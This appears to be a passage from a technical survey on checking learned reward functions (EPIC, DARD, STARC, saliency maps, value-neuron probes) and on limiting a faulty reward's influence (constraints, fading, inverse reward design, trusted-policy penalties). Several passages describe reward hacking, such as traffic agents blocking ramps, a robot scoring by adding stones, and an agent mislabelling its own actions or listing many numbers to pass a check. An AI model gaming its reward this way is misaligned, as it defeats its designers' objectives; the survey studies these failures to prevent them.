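Inspecting a learned reward directly can reveal faults even when scores are good. For example, a user who sees only the step count has no reason to suspect that a paint shaker is shaking the step counter, but someone who reads the reward formula may notice that it rewards steps however they are produced. The methods a designer can use depend on whether they have a trusted reward for comparison, a function short enough to read, a simulator for training more agents, or access to the internals of a trained network.

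### Distance from a reference reward

The outer loop that trains an intrinsic reward already uses the designer's objective. If that objective assigns a reward to each step, the learned reward can be compared with it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance measures for cases like this, where the true reward is known. When a reward comes from people's judgements, there is usually no correct reward to compare it with.

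Plain subtraction is a poor measure, since doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the best policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes. They named it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It takes three steps:

1. Remove the shaping from each reward R by computing

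$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capitals S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions.

2. Draw a sample of transitions and find the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The agent that could loop between A and B shows how the first step works, if we leave out the final state. Its potential-based bonus was 1 for moving from A to B and −1.11 for moving back. By the same formula, staying at B earns −0.11 and staying at A earns 0. The average is 0.5 for transitions out of A, −0.611 for those out of B and −0.056 overall. The bonus for moving from A to B therefore becomes

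$$1 + 0.9 \times (-0.611) - 0.5 - 0.9 \times (-0.056) \approx 0,$$

and the other three entries vanish too. The programmer's original bonus, which charged nothing for the way back, leaves 0.275 for the same move, because it is not shaping.

If ρ = 1, the distance is 0, and the rewards differ only by shaping and scale on the sampled transitions. The distance is 0.71 for unrelated rewards (ρ = 0) and 1 for exactly opposite ones (ρ = −1).

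A small distance limits regret. If an agent follows the best policy for a second reward, its regret by the reference reward $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the size of the rewards, and K is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99 the factor 16/(1 − γ) is already 1,600, and on a 6-by-6 grid with four actions, K can be as high as 5,184 even for a uniform sample.

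The measured distance between a learned reward and the true one depends heavily on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze that matched the true one everywhere except near a spot behind a wall, which it rewarded more than the goal. Agents trained on it scored −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert's runs and 0.017 on transitions from random movement. The distance rose to 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of the two, which reached the spot more often.

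### Taking the environment into account

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions. A neural network that learned its reward from a home robot's experience may output any number for teleporting across the room. To avoid this problem, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD, a distance that draws next states from a model of the environment. In a test with a simulated robot arm, agents trained on one learned reward scored 82.3 and agents trained on another scored 32.8. EPIC put the worse reward closer to the true one (0.165, against 0.182 for the better reward), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 for the worse reward, 0.050 for the better). DARD assumes that the environment's dynamics stay much the same after training, and Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret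 bound for it.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards with stronger guarantees. These distances remove shaping and ignore how a reward is split among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. They then scale both rewards to a standard size and measure the gap between them. The distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies alike in the given environment. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range of possible returns. Any other distance with both bounds is within constant factors of it.

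On a grid that wraps around at the edges, with all eight moves equally common in the sample, the two rewards for the slippery floor have a correlation of 0.58 and an EPIC distance of 0.46, whatever the floor is like. A STARC distance between them, however, is 0 on the slippery floor, where they lead to the same behaviour, and at its maximum on the dry floor, where they lead in opposite directions. So a designer who can describe the new environment can use a STARC distance to check a reward for it in advance.

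Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. These distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the ranking was correct, but an overestimate as large as 0.90 makes the upper bound on regret useless.

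Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that samples usually cover very few of the conceivable transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Low coverage distorts the averages used in EPIC and DARD. The best STARC distances need value functions, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. The paper proposes a variant of EPIC with extra averaging terms that tolerates low coverage better.

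### What a distance leaves out

Two rewards at distance zero can still train agents very differently. In the hungry-and-thirsty grid, whether a hungry step earned 0 or slightly less made a large difference, but the two versions differ only by a constant and a change of scale, so all three distances between them are zero. The opposite error is just as likely. Rewards for opening boxes or for avoiding thirst lie at some distance from a reward for eating, yet they made limited agents eat more. A distance is therefore evidence about optimum preservation, and discarding every distant reward would remove many that achieve training preservation.

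Some learned rewards depend on more than a single transition. The network of Zheng and colleagues takes the agent's whole lifetime history as input, so the same step can earn different rewards in different episodes. Treating each history as a separate state would give far too many states to inspect. An agent that visits one of three objects in each of 50 episodes has about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences of visits. Zheng and colleagues instead picked a few histories and plotted the total reward for walking to each object after them. Such plots can show what a reward encourages in typical cases, but they would not show a strange response to a rare history.

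### Making a reward readable

A designer who has no reference reward to compare against can try to simplify the learned reward and look at it. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for a potential-based shaping term that makes most rewards close to zero or makes them change smoothly over time. The simplified reward ranks policies exactly as the original does. On a 10-by-10 grid, they took a reward of 1 at the goal, hid it under random shaping, and recovered something close to the reward they started with.

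The method worked less well on grid rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons of behaviour, which stayed noisy. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that the learned rewards contained real errors, since the method would have removed harmless shaping. They also warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn. This warning is serious for an intrinsic reward because simplification may remove the part that guides a short-sighted agent to the goal, so the designer should look at both the original and the simplified reward.

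A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect the reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to reproduce a simple reward of 1 when the agent reaches and covers a goal square in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. Knowing whether the agent has just covered the goal requires the image from before the move, but the saliency map showed that the network used almost only the image from after it. The researchers guessed that the network had instead learned to give 1 whenever no goal is visible.

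They tested the guess with counterfactual inputs, which are handmade images that would not occur in training. When they deleted the goal, the reward was close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the reward for reaching one of them was about 0. Even so, new agents trained on this reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The rule would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

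Saliency can point to a flaw in a learned reward without showing whether the flaw affects the agent's behaviour. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied on the score display. Its output became noisy when the display was hidden, but agents trained on it still scored 540, or 58% of what agents trained on the true reward scored with the display hidden. With the display visible, they had scored 712, only 41% of the score with the true reward. Michaud and colleagues explain that a large change to a reward can leave behaviour the same, as when the reward is multiplied by a large constant, while a small change, such as swapping the rewards of the two best states, can redirect the agent.

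A designer can also restrict the reward to a readable form from the start. In one of Devidze's methods, an expert designs a reward that is non-zero in only a few states but still preserves the optimal policies and speeds up learning. The expert must already know the optimal policy and its values, which rules the method out for most problems where a designer would search for a reward. Decision trees are another readable form, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that such restrictions can hurt performance, and instead explains an unrestricted reward after it has been learned.

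Short formulas over named measurements, the form that DERL searches, are easier still to check. One of them was $g_1 + g_2 \cdot g_3/2 - g_4/3$, which combines task success ($g_1$) with step scores between 0 and 1 for the three thirds of a run. Without training anything, a reader can quickly work out that a failed run earns at most 0.5 and a successful one at least 0.67, so every success earns more than every failure. The plain average of the four measurements lacks this property, since a success can earn as little as 0.25, less than a failure with good step scores.

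The rest of the formula is harder to judge. A successful run with perfect step scores in the first two thirds earns 1.5 if its last third scores 0, and 1.17 if its last third scores 1. Because the agent labels its own actions, it could increase its reward by mislabelling the final ones, though the formula doesn't show whether it would learn to do so. The measurements' names can also mislead. In the maths version, Cheng and colleagues include a measurement that checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text, which a model could satisfy by listing many numbers.

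### Training new agents on the reward

The most direct test is to train agents on the learned reward and score them by the designer's objective, but a test run only in the original environment can miss a serious fault. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A and scores well. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Blocking A during the test would have exposed the mistake.

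The test should also use new agents, trained from scratch on the finished reward. In the maze experiment, two versions of one method trained a reward and a policy together. These policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the routes the first policies took and wrong elsewhere. LIRPG's final rewards should be tested in the same way.

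A low score could mean that the reward is bad or that the altered task is hard, so the test needs a control. When Zheng and colleagues gave their learned reward to Q-learning agents, they also trained Q-learning agents on the designer's own reward, so a difference between the two groups reflects the reward.

Such tests soon require many training runs. Five environments, three kinds of agent, five repetitions and two rewards make 150 runs, more than DERL-base needed to find its reward. The tests also prove little about rare failures. If a reward fails in one environment out of ten, it will still pass 30 randomly chosen tests about 4% of the time. It makes sense to use methods that need less computation to decide what to test. The counterfactual pictures, for instance, suggest testing in a world with an object that removes the goals, which random variation would be unlikely to produce. Where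 a badly trained agent could hurt someone, as in driving or health care, the tests have to stay in simulation.

### Value signals inside a language model

Finally, one can look inside the trained agent, which may have formed its own estimate of how well it is doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such an estimate in models that solve maths problems. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well when they kept less than 1% of its inputs. They call the coordinates of the model's activity that they kept "value neurons". The predictions were only moderately accurate before the model began its answer, but they improved by the end of the answer.

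The researchers trained a second probe to predict how the model's chance of success changed after each paragraph of a solution. They estimated that chance by letting the model finish the solution several times from each point. Again, a small set of neurons was enough. In their examples, the activity of one of these neurons rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made a logical error. They named these "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward.

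To test whether a seven-billion-parameter model uses its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it almost unchanged. In one layer, zeroing the top 1% of value neurons cut accuracy on two other reasoning tests by 16 and 40 percentage points, but changed it by less than four points on two tests of factual recall.

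The paper's abstract describes this as causal evidence that the neurons encode reward-related information, but its section on the experiments calls the evidence preliminary. Training the probe on different answers might select different neurons. Some of the selected neurons also have unusually large activity, so silencing them might disrupt reasoning whatever they represent. In one layer, removing neurons chosen by a standard method for identifying important neurons, which doesn't use reward information, also lowered accuracy, by 27 points. A more informative experiment would increase the supposed value signal and test whether the model then acts as if success were more likely, for instance by checking its work less.

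The probes can detect only what their training labels describe. Xu and colleagues labelled answers as right or wrong, so their method could not have shown that a model was tracking something else, such as answer length. A model can also predict success without pursuing it, much as the CoinRun agent walked past the spot its value function rated highest.

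## Limiting how far a learned reward can steer an agent

Inspection can miss a fault, so a designer may also want to limit the damage a faulty reward can do. Potential-based shaping does this by restricting the form of the reward, while other methods allow any form and restrict the reward's influence on the agent.

Most of these methods depend on the designer's own score, which can be wrong too. Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot counts cans by weighing the bin, so the robot could also score by filling it with stones. Some of the methods would keep the robot away from the stones, while others would push it towards them.

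### A constraint on the task return

Agents usually receive a curiosity bonus with a fixed weight, but the best weight differs from task to task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, use a constraint instead. Their method, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_E(\pi'),$$

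where $J_E$ is a policy's return by the designer's objective and $J_{E+I}$ is its return with the bonus included. An exact solution would always be one of the designer's best policies, and the bonus would only choose between policies that tie.

In practice nobody knows the best possible task return in advance. EIPO therefore trains two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on the mixture $(1+\alpha)\,r^E + r^I$. It then compares their task returns to adjust the multiplier α, which cannot fall below zero:

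$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - c\,\big[J_E(\pi_{\text{mixed}}) - J_E(\pi_{\text{task}})\big].$$

Here c is a step size. With c = 0.01, if the mixed policy earns 80 and the task-only policy earns 100, α rises by 0.2 and the task reward counts for more. If the mixed policy earns 120 instead, α falls by 0.2 and the bonus has more influence. To reduce the experience it needs, EIPO plays with one policy at a time and uses the results to update the other. This update is accurate only while the two policies behave alike.

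In a small test world, a goal at the top gave a reward of 1 per step, while dots in a corridor at the bottom moved every episode and so kept triggering a novelty bonus. An agent with the ordinary RND bonus was drawn to the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus. With EIPO, α fell for about the first half-million steps while the agent explored, and rose after about a million steps, once the agent had found the goal.

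On 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimated that a run with the RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring a run with no bonus. When EIPO controlled the same bonus, the probability rose to 0.65. On the games where curiosity helps most, EIPO did about as well as the ordinary bonus. A version that kept the two policies similar but dropped the constraint did not produce this improvement. With Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error bonus, EIPO's gains were less consistent.

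These results are evidence of training preservation on many games, but how well the constraint works depends on the task-only policy. If neither policy has found any task reward, both earn zero, and the constraint doesn't limit how far the bonus can steer the agent. The weighed bin is a worse case because once the task-only policy learns to collect stones, the constraint pushes the mixed policy to match its score, which may be impossible without collecting stones too.

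### Fading the reward out

A simpler method is to reduce the intrinsic reward's weight to zero on a fixed schedule, as PIES does, so that the agent finishes training on the designer's reward alone. Brown and Young found that goals from early training can persist through later training, so the agent may still not reach one of the best policies under the designer's reward.

The schedule can be hard to choose. In a many-room grid world tested in *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023), one decay rate made the bonus very small before the agent had found a goal, so the agent sometimes learned nothing useful. Half that rate was too slow, and the agent focused less on the task reward late in training. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant gains from fading in almost all its test worlds, but those gains depended heavily on the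 schedule. A fixed schedule also cannot adjust when the agent needs to explore late in training. In the Atari game Carnival, EIPO lowered α near the end of training and the score jumped. Across all the games, EIPO outscored a steadily fading bonus with probability 0.59.

Researchers have also faded rewards that come from trained networks:

- *Visceral Machines* (2018) used a network's predictions of people's physiological responses as a reward for simulated driving. By episode 95 this reward made up less than 2% of the total. The agent had learned early on not to crash, and its episodes became longer.
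- *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) learns a reward from imperfect expert data. Fast fading worked better when the expert was weak, and slow fading when the expert was nearly as good as an ordinary trained agent.
- *ICPO* (2025) trains language models partly on a reward computed from their own answer probabilities. The reward's weight rises during the first 40% of training and then falls, because answers that are still unlikely near the end may be noise.

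Fading suits an agent that needs help only while it learns, so it does not suit the worm-hunting agent, which needs its bonus permanently. Fading also does not protect against a faulty score, since the robot with the weighed bin would finish training rewarded only for the bin's weight.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the agent treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The method assumes the designer probably wrote a reward that works well in the training environment. If that environment had no lava, a reward that leaves out lava is therefore only weak evidence about what the designer wants the agent to do when it encounters some.

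In their model, a reward is a set of weights w on measurable features, such as the number of steps or lava squares. After the designer supplies a reward $\tilde w$, the probability that the true reward is w becomes

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tilde w)}}{\sum_v e^{\beta\, w\cdot\phi(v)}}.$$

P(w) is the prior probability of w, and φ(v) is the average features of the behaviour that reward v produces in training. The sum is over every reward the designer might have written. A larger β means a more reliable designer.

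Suppose there are two candidates for the true reward. Both give 10 for reaching a target and subtract 1 for each step, but only one subtracts 6 for crossing lava. If the training world had no lava, every behaviour in it has the same value under both candidates, so the formula leaves each candidate at its prior probability, say one half.

The robot later meets a four-step route through lava and an eight-step route around it. The short route is worth 6 if lava is harmless and 0 if it isn't, while the detour is worth 2 either way. An agent that maximises the average would cross the lava, since the short route averages 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent chooses the route with the best worst case, so it takes the detour.

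If the training world had contained these two routes and the supplied reward had sent the robot around the lava, the probability of the second candidate, under which lava is costly, would have risen from 50% to 98%. With β = 1 and one possible reward for each route, a designer who considered lava harmless would have supplied that reward with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^6)$, about 2%, compared with $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, about 88%, for a designer who considered it costly.

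The experiments used maps of dirt and grass for training and maps with 5% lava for testing. Cautious agents entered the lava less often than agents that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the agent saw 50 raw measurements per square, with no direct indicator of lava. With a reward fitted to 1,000 examples of safe terrain, the cautious agent still avoided lava. When the reward instead used the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

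This caution would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards, and it works only if one of them is close to the true reward. It also needs an accurate model of the agent. The forager's best reward favours neglected actions over eating, so if the method assumed a perfect planner, it could infer that the designer cares more about variety than about worms.

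If the training building contained no stones, "a heavy bin" and "cans in the bin" would explain the reward equally well, and a cautious robot would collect only cans. But if the supplied reward had already led the robot to collect stones in training, the method would count that as evidence that the designer wants stones.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer may already have a trusted policy that behaves acceptably, such as a model of ordinary human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses such a policy to define reward hacking. The definition requires the training reward, called the proxy, to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

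In a traffic simulation, for example, a high average speed usually goes with short travel times. But self-driving cars trained on average speed alone blocked the entry ramps to the highway, so that traffic already on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. People hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so this failure could not be predicted from the correlation in ordinary driving.

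The theorem limits this risk by measuring how far the new policy π departs from the trusted policy $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde J}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

ΔJ and $\Delta\tilde J$ are the gains in true and proxy return over the trusted policy, and σ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. The χ² distance compares how often the two policies take each action in each situation, and it grows quickly when a combination of situation and action that is rare under the trusted policy becomes common under the other.

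Suppose the trusted policy does something 1% of the time and r = 0.8. If the new policy does it 2% of the time, χ² is about 0.01, and any proxy gain above 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. If the new policy does it 50% of the time, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain must exceed 2.95 standard deviations to guarantee a true gain. The theorem doesn't show that such a gain is possible.

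Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a penalty on the proxy return. The table gives true scores for two penalties, where higher is better. One penalty covers only differences in the choice of action, and the other also covers differences in the situations that follow.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
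| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 | – |

The insulin task shows why situations matter. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two penalties are the same. In the chatbot task, the proxy was a small reward model learned from people's preferences, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

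These scores are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and a designer without the true reward could not identify that strength. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent against the worst reward consistent with the correlation, and reports better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

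Staying close to the trusted policy gives some protection even if the designer's score is wrong. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's return under any reward differs from the trusted policy's by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations of that reward. If the trusted policy never puts stones in the bin, χ² becomes infinite as soon as the robot does, regardless of the scale's reading. In practice, a trained network estimates this distance, so the penalty is finite. The same penalty also discourages the agent from exploring places the trusted policy never visits, and such exploration is often the purpose of an intrinsic reward.

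### Widening the training environments

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and train the agent on a wider range of levels. The minimax-regret method looks for levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that this could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even when no level in the original training set distinguished it from the intended one, provided that random edits could create such levels. Choosing levels by lowest return instead of largest shortfall can fail, because levels where even the best policy scores poorly can dominate the selection.

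The method relies on the reward being right in those levels. If the reward is the weight of the bin, a robot that collects only cans would have its largest shortfall in buildings full of stones, so the method would train it there until it learned to use the stones.

A designer can also allow for an agent that differs from what they expected. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) choose rewards with a safety margin, so that the rewards still have their intended effect despite small errors in predicting how the agent perceives them or chooses between nearly equal actions.

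### Keeping the outer loop running

The outer loop normally stops once the designer has chosen a reward. If it keeps running after deployment, it can respond to unanticipated changes. For example, the outer loop of BARFI, by Gupta and colleagues, could cut the weight of a hand-written bonus to zero if the bonus proved harmful.

A correction can come only after some harm has occurred. In the hypothetical Boxes world without food, a search that scores whole lifetimes would detect the harm from opening boxes only after a full lifetime. The LIRPG algorithm of Zheng and colleagues updates its reward along with the policy, so it could react sooner. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, retraining a reward model as the policy changes keeps the model closer to current behaviour, but it also means the agent learns from a reward that keeps changing.

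Correcting the learned reward throughout deployment requires the designer's score the whole time, and it does not protect against errors in that score. If the score were the weight of the robot's bin, for example, the correction would raise the learned reward for collecting stones.

### Costs and tests on learned rewards

| Method | What the designer must supply | Main cost | Learned rewards in tests |
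|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on task return | Task reward during training | Training a second policy | RND and prediction error |
| Fading | A schedule | Trial runs to tune it | Rewards from expert data, physiological predictions and answer probabilities |
| Inverse reward design | Training environments, candidate rewards and a model of the agent | Planning for many candidates | Rewards fitted to labelled terrain |
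| Trusted policy | An acceptable policy | A network to estimate the distance; less exploration | A reward model learned from preferences |
| Minimax regret | A simulator and a reliable reward | Finding levels and estimating the best return | None; the task rewards were hand-written |
| Continued outer loop | The designer's score after deployment | Constant measurement; harm before correction | LIRPG's rewards, during training |

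An outer loop has also worked outside simulation, on a physical off-road vehicle. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports that adjusting the weights of hand-written rewards to suit the learner's current ability improved on manually designed rewards.

Chen, Hadfield-Menell, Laidlaw and their colleagues did not test their methods on rewards found by evolution or program search. A designer could combine some of the methods. For example, a penalty for leaving a trusted policy could limit the harm an agent does before a continued outer loop corrects its reward.
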